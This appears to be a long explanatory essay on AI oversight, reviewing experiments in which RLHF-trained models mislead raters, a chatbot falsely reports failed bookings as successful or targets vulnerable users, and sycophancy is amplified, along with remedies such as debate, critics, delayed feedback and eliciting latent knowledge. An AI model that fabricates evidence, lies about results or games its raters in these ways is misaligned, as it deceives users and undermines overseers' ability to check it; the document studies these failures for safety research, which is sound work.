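Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human preferences makes language models more convincing without making them more accurate. In one task, the model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The stories average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, but the 35 raters had three minutes. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run it and write their own tests.

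The researchers knew the correct answers, which came from readers without a time limit for the stories and from about 34 tests per problem for the programs. Raters judged answers to 250 questions for each task, before and after training, without knowing which version of the model had produced them. The human study took 150 hours.

Training used automatic substitutes for raters. For the stories, the researchers tried one reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and another fitted to votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. This rule imitated the raters in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

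| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward, raters of the trained model were wrong 58.5% of the time on a yes-or-no question, which is worse than chance. Raters put slightly more effort into checking programs from the trained model, spending longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing more tests.

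The trained story model made up more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model's behavior was closer to the fake grasp, because its wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests that a rater wrote. Wrong programs from the earlier model usually failed the first test. In one example, raters could easily see that the earlier model's program was broken, even though it passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and the trained model's program passed only 26.8%.

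Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with this experiment when they read its code. During training, the code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, judge whether the remaining text contained enough information to answer the question, and its answer was no for 86–88% of the examples. A model that has to guess between two answers that often can expect an accuracy of at most about 57%. The reward models were given only the question, the two answers and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

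They then reran the story task with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original set-up it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the new model and prompts but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance. Because it didn't fall as the reward rose, they concluded that the reward hacking had disappeared even without the full stories. But this test only detects reward hacking that lowers accuracy, and a model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near 50% may still be learning to sound right.

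Wen and colleagues replied that they withheld the information by design, since real raters often can't check long texts. This is true of many raters, but it doesn't explain why the policy had to answer questions about stories it couldn't read. Like a robot that can't locate the ball, the policy could hardly improve at the task, so the main way left to earn reward was to sound convincing.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so the finding that people accepted more wrong answers still stands. Their work undermines the claim that ordinary, well-run training causes this. The programming result is somewhat less affected, but there too the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs, which would make the raters' job harder for a mundane technical reason.

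### Feedback from users

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Carroll had himself helped demonstrate this in a different setting, where the feedback comes from a chatbot's users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

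In the booking task, a user asks the chatbot to book something like a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tend to give a thumbs-down if the chatbot mentions the error. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. As with the robot hand, the person giving feedback rates an honest failure poorly and can't tell a false success from a real one. But the chatbot's input included the error message, whereas nobody knows whether the robot's policy had information about depth.

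The researchers then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such bad weather. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to patch such problems one at a time, because after the filter removed the obvious behaviour, the chatbot learned one that was harder to catch.

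In another task, the users talked about personal problems, and only 2% of them would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave the rest appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language were no worse than before. Adding safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training data, reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the model's scores on safety tests.

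The use of simulated users is a weakness, because the simulation determines what earns a thumbs-up. The experiment shows that a model can learn to find a vulnerable minority during training, but it gives little evidence of how many real users are vulnerable in this way. Paid raters are also harder to target, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

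Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) filled part of this gap with a study of real people in *RLHS*. They trained a shopping assistant on immediate ratings from a simulated customer, then had 100 people use it. Participants needed a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant about it. Their average rating of the service was 3.74 out of 5 straight after deciding. Once buyers had learned whether the product met their needs, the average fell to 2.65, and 64% of buyers regretted their purchase. Immediate ratings had no significant correlation with how well people had done.

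### When training amplifies the mistake

Training doesn't exploit every mistake that raters make. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia worked out when training does exploit them, by studying models that agree with a user's false belief.

Let p be the fraction of the original model's answers that agree with the false belief, and let r be the reward for an answer. The number β measures how strongly training pursues reward. Let m₁ be the average of exp(βr) over the answers that agree, and m₀ the same average over the answers that correct the user. In an idealised version of training that balances reward against staying close to the original model, the new fraction of agreeing answers is

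$$p' = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. Suppose the original model agrees 30% of the time and β is 1. Agreement rises to 54% if agreeing answers all earn 1 more than corrections, and falls to 14% if they all earn 1 less. If the original model agrees only 1% of the time, the same advantage of 1 raises agreement to 2.7%, so a model that is confident of the facts has some protection.

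Strong training can also reverse the effect of weak training. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so obviously bad that they lose 99% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, the first group's reward is 0.41 higher than a correction's and the second group's is 4.6 lower, so the average reward for agreeing is slightly lower than for correcting. Very weak training makes agreement slightly rarer. But at β = 1, agreement rises from 30% to about 37%, because training has almost eliminated the obviously bad answers and favours the remaining agreeing answers over corrections. This illustrates the worry about oversight that training removes the mistakes raters notice while keeping the ones they like.

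Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on about 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then generated several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest.

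The premise that training exploits raters' mistakes was therefore true for a large minority of these prompts. It was apparently true for the robot as well. Nobody knows how many of the 2017 project's other tasks involved rater mistakes that training could have exploited but didn't.

### Whether capability makes errors harder to see

None of these experiments properly tests the premise about capability. Wen and colleagues compared models of the same size before and after training. Williams and colleagues found harmful behaviour in several sizes of Google's Gemma 2 models, up to 27 billion parameters, but they didn't measure whether people found the larger models' behaviour harder to detect. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier studies in which sycophancy increased with model size, which is relevant but doesn't show that the sycophancy became harder to detect.

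Chandna and colleagues' rerun offers some evidence on the other side. With full stories, the newer model could earn reward by answering correctly, and it did, as the comparison between c and d predicts when c rises. It would be a mistake to generalise from this to tasks where a correct answer is much harder to find or recognise.

A better test would have the same raters spend equal time judging answers from models of very different ability, on questions with known answers. The researchers would record each model's accuracy and the fraction of its wrong answers that raters accept. If that fraction rose faster than accuracy, the result would support the argument, which the robot episode can't do.

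### Wentworth's argument about warning signs

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) takes the more pessimistic view that human feedback is worse than a method that merely misses some problems. Engineers normally build something, see what goes wrong, and fix it. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some bugs, but they also stop the software from reporting others. The dashboard shows fewer errors while the product gets worse, and nobody can see what needs fixing.

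Wentworth thinks human feedback does the same thing to AI. It fixes the problems that raters see, while selecting for behaviour whose problems they overlook. A later catastrophe might therefore come without warning signs. He adds that this selection also happens at low levels of capability, and a hand that hovers in front of a ball is a very good example.

This argument combines two effects. In the first, training reduces visible errors but not hidden ones. Suppose a system makes a visible error in 10% of its answers and a hidden one in 2%, and training cuts the visible errors to 0.5% of answers. Hidden errors rise from 17% of all errors to 80%, so people have less warning that anything is wrong, although the system makes fewer errors than before. In the second, training creates hidden errors that wouldn't otherwise exist, as it seems to have done with the fake grasp, so the system gets worse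 as well as harder to check.

OpenAI's team noticed the fake grasp and added the white lines. The raters' mistake didn't stop the cycle of building, checking and fixing, because the developers weren't limited to what the raters had said. I think this is a good reply to the strongest version of Wentworth's claim, that feedback from raters removes the warning signs altogether.

The episode is weak evidence of how often such problems go unnoticed. We know about the fake grasp because someone noticed it, and a fake that nobody noticed would have been recorded as a success.

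The repair also depended on favourable conditions: someone could find out what the hand was really doing, the team understood that the missing information was depth, and they could easily add it to the picture. Conditions are similar for many language-model tasks. An airline's records show whether a booking exists, and a larger set of tests shows whether a program works.

Sometimes a problem is visible only across many answers. Chandna and colleagues became suspicious of the story experiment because their trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. A rater who sees only one answer can't notice this. The equivalent for the robot would be a log showing that the ball had not moved in a thousand grasps rated successful.

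The reply fails when nobody knows what markings to add. Wentworth describes a medieval lord who watches an enemy make gunpowder from dung, coal and brimstone. The lord has no reason to think this more dangerous than a religious ceremony, and he lacks the background to check an adviser's claim that the powder will explode. He can see everything that happens but doesn't know how to interpret it, and extra markings on the scene would not give him that knowledge.

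Researchers can still estimate how often an oversight method fails by testing it on problems whose answers they know but their raters don't, as Wen and colleagues did. Applying that estimate to problems nobody can check requires assuming that the two sets of problems are similar in the ways that matter. That assumption is hard to test for the same reason that the problems are hard to check.

### Extra instruments

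The most direct remedy is to measure what raters can't see. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests combining several rewards, such as different proxies for the same goal, because one behaviour is less likely to exploit them all, but warns that some bad behaviour may still affect every one. For the robot hand, a second camera with a sufficiently different view would have avoided this problem.

An accurate instrument may be too expensive to use every time. In the earlier worked example, raters valued hovering at 0.8 and trying to grasp at 0.24, while the true values were 0 and 0.3. Suppose a side camera reveals the true value in a fraction q of attempts. Trying then earns more than hovering when

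$$0.24(1-q) + 0.3q > 0.8(1-q), \quad \text{or} \quad q > 0.65$$

So the team would have to check about two-thirds of attempts. They could check far fewer if they penalized each fake that the camera revealed. If they checked only 5% of attempts, the penalty would have to be more than about 10 times the value of a real grasp. A reward predictor that received the ball's coordinates might need even fewer checks, since it could learn from the checked attempts what a fake looks like and apply this to the unchecked ones.

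The best recent evidence for this remedy is the rerun by Chandna and colleagues, in which only the full stories raised accuracy well above chance. But both the reward model and the policy received the full story, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of informing one from the benefit of informing the other.

### Critiques written by AI

A critic is a model that reads an answer and points out possible mistakes, so the rater can check those places first. This helps when the evidence is available but easy to miss, such as one bad line in a long program. In the robot example, a critic might write that the hand's shadow falls well in front of the ball.

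Even a fairly accurate critic might not be enough to make training favour real grasping. Suppose it flags 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of real grasps, and that raters initially put the probability that the overlapping picture shows a real grasp at 0.8. If they update correctly, that probability falls to 0.31 after a flag and rises to 0.97 without one. Hovering is then worth 0.37 on average, while trying to grasp, with its 30% success rate, is worth 0.27, so training still favours hovering. If the critic is right 95% of the time on both fakes and real grasps, hovering is worth 0.21 and trying 0.28, so training favours the real task.

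These figures assume that the critic's mistakes are random. A policy in training will tend to find the fakes that the critic misses, which would make the critic less accurate in practice than in a test. Wen and colleagues note that most studies of critiques and similar aids haven't tested them on subtle errors that mislead people. Li and colleagues' monitor resembles this approach, but it read the full record of the agent's actions. A critic given only the raters' flat clip could not have found a gap that the clip didn't show.

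### Debate

In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person judges which has the better case. Proponents hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute, so a judge who couldn't have found the flaw alone can recognise it when an opponent points it out. For the fake grasp, one model would argue that the hand is holding the ball, and the other would argue that it isn't, perhaps by pointing to the shadow or asking to see the hand lift.

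If the clip shows no shadow and the rules don't allow new evidence, the judge has two confident statements and a picture that fits both. Wentworth makes this objection with the medieval lord, who can't tell whether to believe the adviser who warns of an explosion or the one who promises a vision of distant lands. Debate can direct a judge's attention to evidence, but it can't make up for evidence or background knowledge the judge lacks.

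Rules that let judges verify claims should help. Part of the story experiment's design came from earlier debate research, in which judges also couldn't read the whole story but had a tool that checked whether each quotation appeared in it. A similar tool for the robot hand would check any distance a debater cites.

In the most recent work, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training with debate reduces reward hacking in reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model replaces the human rater. It cites a research update whose title reports more accurate proposals "alongside judge hacking". Debaters earn reward by persuading the judge, so they can still learn to exploit its weaknesses.

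### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Leike and five colleagues, describes a way to build up from tasks that people can judge to harder ones. People first train a simple helper with their own feedback. The helper then helps them evaluate a harder task, and the system they train on that task can help with the next one.

For the robot, the first helper could estimate the distance between the hand and the ball. Raters would train it on scenes filmed from two sides, where they can see the right answer. Its estimates would then go to raters judging grasps from a single camera. This would probably have caught the fake grasp if the helper had some way to judge depth from that single view, such as shadows or the ball's known size.

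The paper proposes a research direction, and the main question is whether errors accumulate. If each stage preserves correct judgement 95% of the time, and mistakes are independent and never corrected later, four stages preserve it 81% of the time. Mistakes that all the helpers share could be worse, because a policy can learn to exploit them. The method also requires every hard task to have parts that are easier to judge. Grasping has such parts, but a long-term economic plan may not.

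### Feedback after the consequences

Raters can also wait and see what happens. Liang and colleagues argue that immediate feedback rewards an AI for raising people's expectations. Let s be the state of the world, z the person's state of mind after talking to the AI, and EU(s, z) the benefit the person can expect from acting in that state. Immediate feedback approximates the foresight value, and delayed feedback the hindsight value:

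$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[EU(s,z)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}[EU(s,z)]$$

The first average uses the person's own belief b, which the AI can influence through what it tells them. The second uses a separate model of the world, P_W, which the conversation doesn't affect, so the AI can raise this average only by leading the person to act in a way that turns out better.

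Suppose a customer needs an 8K television and the shop has none. The assistant claims that one model has 8K, and the customer is 90% sure this is true. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. The lie has a foresight value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and a hindsight value of −1. Honesty is worth 0 by both measures, so the lie earns more reward than honesty unless the feedback is delayed.

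Letting real people suffer the consequences of bad advice during training would be slow and sometimes harmful, so Liang and colleagues simulated the consequences with a language model and showed them to a simulated rater. They tested the resulting assistant on another 100 people. Its immediate ratings were almost the same as those of the assistant trained on immediate feedback (3.69 against 3.74), but its ratings after the outcome were higher (3.71 against 2.65), and fewer buyers had regrets (23% against 64%). On a scale where 1 is the best possible purchase and −1 an unsuitable one, the average result rose from −0.16 to 0.43.

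This remedy would almost certainly have caught the fake grasp. The team could have ended every clip with a scripted lift of the arm and asked raters to judge only after seeing it. Simulated consequences would also work if they came from the physics simulator, but a predictive model trained on the same flat video might wrongly show the ball rising with the hand.

Waiting works less well when the harm is slow. Wentworth gives the example of leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly and harmed people over decades. A laboratory test would have taken just as long to reveal the damage, and a simulation would have revealed it only if its builders already knew what lead does to the brain.

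## Eliciting latent knowledge: does the system know it is not holding the object?

An extra camera or a delayed judgement adds evidence from outside the AI system, but the system itself may also contain useful evidence. If a robot's network has computed that the hand is half a metre short of the ball, people could ask it, provided they could train it to answer honestly. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), uses "latent knowledge" for what a model has computed internally but doesn't report. The problem of getting a model to report this knowledge is called ELK.

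### The diamond in the SmartVault

Their example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and a great many devices that people don't know how to operate well, so an AI system operates them in three steps:

1. A model called the predictor takes what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video that the camera would record next.
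2. People judge some of these predicted videos, and another model learns to imitate their judgements.
3. A search procedure tries many sequences of actions and carries out the one whose predicted video should please people most.

(This predictor forecasts video. The reward predictor of 2017 forecast raters' choices.)

People can understand a simple plan, such as closing a door, but they can judge a complicated one only by its predicted video. A plan can make that video look fine by swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera. The search procedure may select such plans because they score as well as plans that actually protect the diamond.

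But the predictor forecast the video correctly. Suppose a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the lens and then takes the diamond. To forecast that the camera will keep showing a diamond, the predictor has to take the picture into account, so it seems natural to say the predictor knows about the tampering.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu don't formally define knowledge, but they list signs that together make a strong case that a model knows something. The question should be about something concrete in the world. Some feature of the model's computation should reliably track the answer, and this tracking should be part of the reason the model does well at its training task. They look for cases so clear that nobody would dispute the word "knows".

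"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" supports installing more cameras but advises against depending on them, because a sufficiently capable planner might find a way to fool every sensor. The paper also says it would be dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system meant to guard it.

### Two ways to answer a question

The first idea is to add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. People train it on scenes simple enough that they are sure of the answers, hoping it will then answer honestly about scenes they can't follow.

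This training could produce two very different reporters. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal representation into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator locates the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the actions and the video to infer what a person who saw them would conclude.

Let z be the predictor's internal state, v(z) the video it forecasts, and a the sequence of actions. For a given question, the two answers are

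$$A_{\text{translator}} = T(z), \qquad A_{\text{simulator}} = H(v(z), a)$$

where T translates the state into an answer and H is a person's reasoning from what they see. In every training scene people can tell what happened, so T(z) and H(v(z), a) agree and both reporters make no errors. The training answers therefore can't determine which one the network learns. If people do make a mistake, the human simulator copies it and the direct translator doesn't, so the training score favours the simulator.

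A human simulator would be useless for detecting plans that fool the camera. It would answer questions about such a plan as a fooled person would, so the search procedure would keep choosing plans of that kind.

### The robot hand in these terms

Suppose the robot has a model that predicts what the raters' camera will show, and a reporter that answers "Is the hand touching the object?" The two kinds of reporter would answer as follows.

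| Scene | What the picture shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real grasp | Hand over ball | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Visible miss | Gap between hand and ball | No | No | No |
| Fake grasp | Hand over ball | No | Yes | No |

The two reporters give different answers only when the grasp is fake, so they score the same on any training set of real grasps and visible misses, however large.

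Adding fake grasps to the training set helps only if they are labeled correctly. Suppose the set contains 45 real grasps, 45 visible misses and 10 fakes, and raters label the fakes "yes" because they look like real grasps. The human simulator then matches all 100 labels, while the direct translator matches only 90. If the labels come from the physics simulator's coordinates instead, the scores are reversed.

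The 2017 reward predictor was already much like a human simulator, because it learned to imitate the raters. The goal of ELK is an output that matches the state of the world even when the raters misjudge it.

The question also has to distinguish gripping the ball from touching it. If asked whether the hand is touching the ball, an honest reporter would answer "yes" even when the hand isn't gripping it.

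The ELK report never mentions the robot hand in its text, although Christiano worked on both and the report's subtitle is "How to tell if your eyes deceive you". Lang and colleagues later linked the two by describing them in adjacent sentences of their survey of related work. They present the robot hand as a case of people misreading what they see and ELK as a proposal for giving people the missing information, but they don't claim that one led to the other.

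### Where the analogy fails

A contact reading from the simulator or a second camera would have shown whether the hand was holding the object, so nobody needed to ask the robot. This is the most obvious difference from the cases ELK is meant for, where no such checks are available.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" lists several ways a reassuring video can be wrong. The closest to the fake grasp is a working camera pointed at a moving picture of a person, since the robot did not tamper with the camera.

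A deeper difference is that the SmartVault has a predictor that must model the tampering to forecast the video. If OpenAI trained the grasping robot like the others in the 2017 project, it had no such predictor, only a policy and a reward predictor. A footnote in the ELK report extends the problem to agents of this kind, but only if they have acquired knowledge that helps them do well in training. A policy rewarded for appearing to grasp the object may do well without representing whether the hand is touching it.

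How close it came would depend on its task and inputs. To stay lined up with the ball, the hand needs the sideways position

$$x_{\text{hand}} = x_{\text{ball}} \times \frac{z_{\text{hand}}}{z_{\text{ball}}}$$

where x is measured from the camera's centre line and z is the distance from the lens. A policy that got this right for a ball anywhere on the table, working from coordinates, would need something equivalent to the ratio of the two depths. When the hand is on the line of sight and the ratio reaches 1, it is at the ball. Such a network would be close to representing contact, whether or not it made any use of the fact.

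A policy could memorise one position for the hand, or line up shapes in the camera image, without representing depth. Nothing published shows which of these happened, or that any network in the 2017 project represented contact.

Researchers with the trained network could have checked whether it represented contact between the hand and the ball. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read some fact from a network's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. But if the policy receives the positions of the hand and the ball, a successful probe might only be calculating the gap from those positions, even if the network doesn't use it. Better evidence would come from changing the supposed contact signal inside the network and seeing whether the hand then moves differently.

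### Training strategies and their counterexamples

Christiano, Cotra and Xu test their ideas on paper, in a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train an honest reporter, and the breaker describes a possible situation in which the training yields a dishonest one. A single coherent counterexample defeats the strategy, even if it is unlikely. They chose this strict standard because they fear a method that works on systems at about human level could fail soon afterwards, leaving little time to find another.

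In one strategy, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people who are watching, and then labels the scene correctly. For the robot, the operator would place the hand in front of the ball and record "no" for whether the hand is holding it. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would then make errors in training.

The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a much more thorough viewer. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software, and the operator exploits number 9. An ordinary viewer considers only numbers 12, 17 and 90, and so sees no tampering. The simulated viewer checks all 100. The reporter therefore correctly labels every trick a person could devise, and matches the training data as well as the direct translator does. It fails only when the AI uses something no person understands, such as an unknown property of transistors that corrupts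 the camera's memory.

This counterexample hardly applies to the robot. People fully understand the trick of putting a hand in front of a ball, so a reporter that had learned to detect every human version of it would also detect the robot's. The SmartVault is a harder problem because its AI may know things that people don't.

The builder can answer by having AI assistants teach people what the AI knows. Even if the assistants are honest, the breaker can object that this takes too much computation. Training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far less computation than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. ARC wants a method that adds only a little to the computation needed to train the original system, because otherwise developers under competitive pressure may skip it.

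A second strategy is to penalise complicated reporters. The human simulator seems to need a whole model of how people reason, while the direct translator only needs to locate each fact in the predictor, so the penalty should favour the translator. The counterexample is a very large predictor that represents the world in unfamiliar terms, such as atoms or fields. Instructions for finding "diamond" among them might be longer than instructions for imitating a person.

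The robot hand exposes a weakness in this strategy even without an exotic predictor. Write y for height, and suppose that the reporter can read all the coordinates. To answer our one question, the translator checks roughly whether

$$(x_{\text{hand}}, y_{\text{hand}}, z_{\text{hand}}) \approx (x_{\text{ball}}, y_{\text{ball}}, z_{\text{ball}})$$

and the simulator checks whether

$$\left(\frac{x_{\text{hand}}}{z_{\text{hand}}}, \frac{y_{\text{hand}}}{z_{\text{hand}}}\right) \approx \left(\frac{x_{\text{ball}}}{z_{\text{ball}}}, \frac{y_{\text{ball}}}{z_{\text{ball}}}\right)$$

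An honest reporter and one that reproduces the human mistake would not differ much in length, because reproducing one simple mistake doesn't require a full model of a person. A penalty on length would therefore favor honesty only slightly, if at all. And if the network stores the scene as a picture, the overlap between the shapes of the hand and the object is probably easier to read from it than whether the hand is holding the object.

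A third strategy uses the order of the predictor's computation. The predictor has to compute what happens in the vault before it can compute what the camera will show. The direct translator can therefore answer once the predictor has computed whether a theft occurs, while the human simulator needs the finished video. So the builder penalizes each reporter for all the computation its answer depends on.

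The breaker then describes a careful thief who first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and steals the diamond only later. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, though the theft may still fail. A reporter that answers "the diamond is safe" as soon as it can show that people will think so therefore finishes before the honest reporter. Similarly, once the robot arm is moving along the line of sight, a reporter could conclude that the raters will see a grasp, before the predictor has worked out whether the fingers will reach the ball.

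The Alignment Research Center later held a contest for new proposals, and its *ELK prize results* describes one that received an honourable mention. The proposal starts from two worlds that look identical on camera, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. The human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so the proposal rewards reporters that are sensitive to what is really happening. A real grasp and a fake one that looked the same on camera would be such a pair. The difficulty is that a reporter could also earn the reward by varying its answers with an irrelevant hidden detail, such as which joint moved last.

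For someone who had to deal with a powerful system at short notice, the ELK report recommends training many different reporters and treating a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering. The reasoning is that a reporter that does well in training and then fails will most likely fail by saying what a person would have said. An alarming answer that no person would have given therefore deserves attention even if only one reporter gives it. For the fake grasp, one direct translator among ten reporters would be enough to make the grasp suspect.

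### Probes and planted errors

Experiments on language models have asked an easier question, which is whether today's networks contain true answers that researchers can read out when the output is wrong. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, did this without telling their probe any correct answers. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one answering yes and one answering no, and recorded the model's activations for both. The probe gives each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises

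$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term keeps the probe from assigning a probability of 0.5 to every statement. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average about 4% more accurate than asking the models directly.

This was encouraging, because the probe had no human labels to imitate. But consistency doesn't distinguish the two reporters. For a fake grasp, the direct translator assigns a probability of 0 to "the hand is touching the ball" and 1 to its opposite, while the human simulator assigns 1 and 0. Both have zero loss. The probe could find what the model represents as true, its prediction of what people would believe, or some other feature that flips between yes and no.

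In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models on 12 datasets to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. They could then train a probe on prompts without "Bob" and test it on prompts with "Bob" to see whether it had learned to track the truth or only the model's answer.

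Probes in the middle layers usually tracked the truth. The best method, logistic regression on pairs of opposite statements, recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful prompts. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random true statement above a random false one. For example, if the model's own output scored 0.95 on truthful prompts and 0.45 with Bob present, a probe that recovered 89% of the gap would score about 0.90 with Bob present.

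This is the best evidence here that a direct translator can be easy to find, since Bob's answers play much the same role as a fooled rater's. But the set-up helped, because the researchers added the errors to models that could already answer the questions, and a short round of fine-tuning may leave the original knowledge easy to recover. A network that had learned to fake grasps from the start might never have had the correct answer at all.

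Roger and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, came closer to the SmartVault. Measurement tampering means making several measurements indicate success when the desired outcome hasn't occurred. They built four text datasets in which a model can predict the measurements. The task is to separate real successes from tampering among the cases where every measurement is positive. If two cameras and a touch sensor all reported a grasp, the equivalent task for the robot would be to find the cases in which something had interfered with all three.

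Their methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible score. The work they left for others included training a policy and measuring success more directly. Training a policy matters because a fixed dataset contains only the tampering its designers thought of.

### Secrets that models keep

More recent work tries to recover information that a model uses but withholds. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to play a version of Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the training text nor the prompt, so the model had to infer it from the hints in its training data.

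They tried two kinds of method. Black-box methods used only the model's inputs and outputs, while the others examined its internal activations. One of these was the logit lens, which treats an intermediate layer as if it were the last and shows which words that layer would make most likely. Another used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of them active at once. Both kinds of method were effective at finding the word.

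The result shows that researchers can recover a fact that a model holds but never states. It doesn't show that they have to look inside the model, since the black-box methods worked as well. The secret was also a single ordinary word, which anyone can recognise once it turns up. Cywiński and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and suggest trying the methods on more complex models.

Other researchers train a model to report on internal states. *Split Personality Training* (2026) contrasts two ways to do this. LatentQA and Activation Oracles train a separate decoder to interpret a model's activations. Split personality training instead gives the model a second persona, which has direct access to the model's internal states and can report on them. In ELK terms, the decoders and the persona are all reporters. ARC asked in 2021 whether a reporter trained on answers that people could check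 would still report the truth in cases they can't, and that question applies to each of these methods.

*MechELK* (2026) sets out a useful way to score such methods. It uses sparse autoencoders on three open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and measures how often a method finds hidden knowledge that is there and how often it reports hidden knowledge that isn't. The rate of false reports deserves more attention than it gets. If 10 of 1,000 apparent grasps are fakes, a detector that catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 5% of the real grasps will raise about 58 alarms, of which only 9 are correct.

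One of its test sets, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions on which models that learned from human text tend to repeat common falsehoods. This is a mild, natural form of the human simulator's error, because the model gives the answer that many people would give. But a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model knows the right one. Some of the errors may come from ignorance, in which case there is no knowledge for any method to elicit.

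### The distance from a solution

ARC counts a training strategy as a solution only if nobody can find a counterexample to it, and none of the researchers behind this work claims to have such a strategy. In December 2021, the ELK report said Christiano saw perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. Three years later, Lang and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved.

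The prospects look better by a practical standard. Researchers can often read true answers out of a network whose output is false, at least when the concepts are familiar and the answers can be checked. This may be enough for many real systems. Christiano, Cotra and Xu acknowledge that the problem could be easy in practice, and that a reporter trained on simple questions might also answer harder ones honestly.

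The experiments don't yet show whether it will, because in most of them the researchers built in the hidden knowledge or the false answers. A harder test would use a system that had learned to mislead its raters without being deliberately taught to, and a fact that the experimenters could see but the raters couldn't.

The robot hand would be an easy place to start. Researchers could train a model on the joint positions, the ball's starting point and the flat video the raters saw, and have it forecast the next few seconds, including a lift of the arm. To forecast well, the model would have to represent whether the fingers were holding the ball, because the ball rises only if they are. The researchers could then train a reporter on raters' answers about only real grasps and visible misses, and test it on fake grasps in clips that end before the lift. By checking its answers against the physics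 simulator, they could tell immediately which kind of reporter they had.
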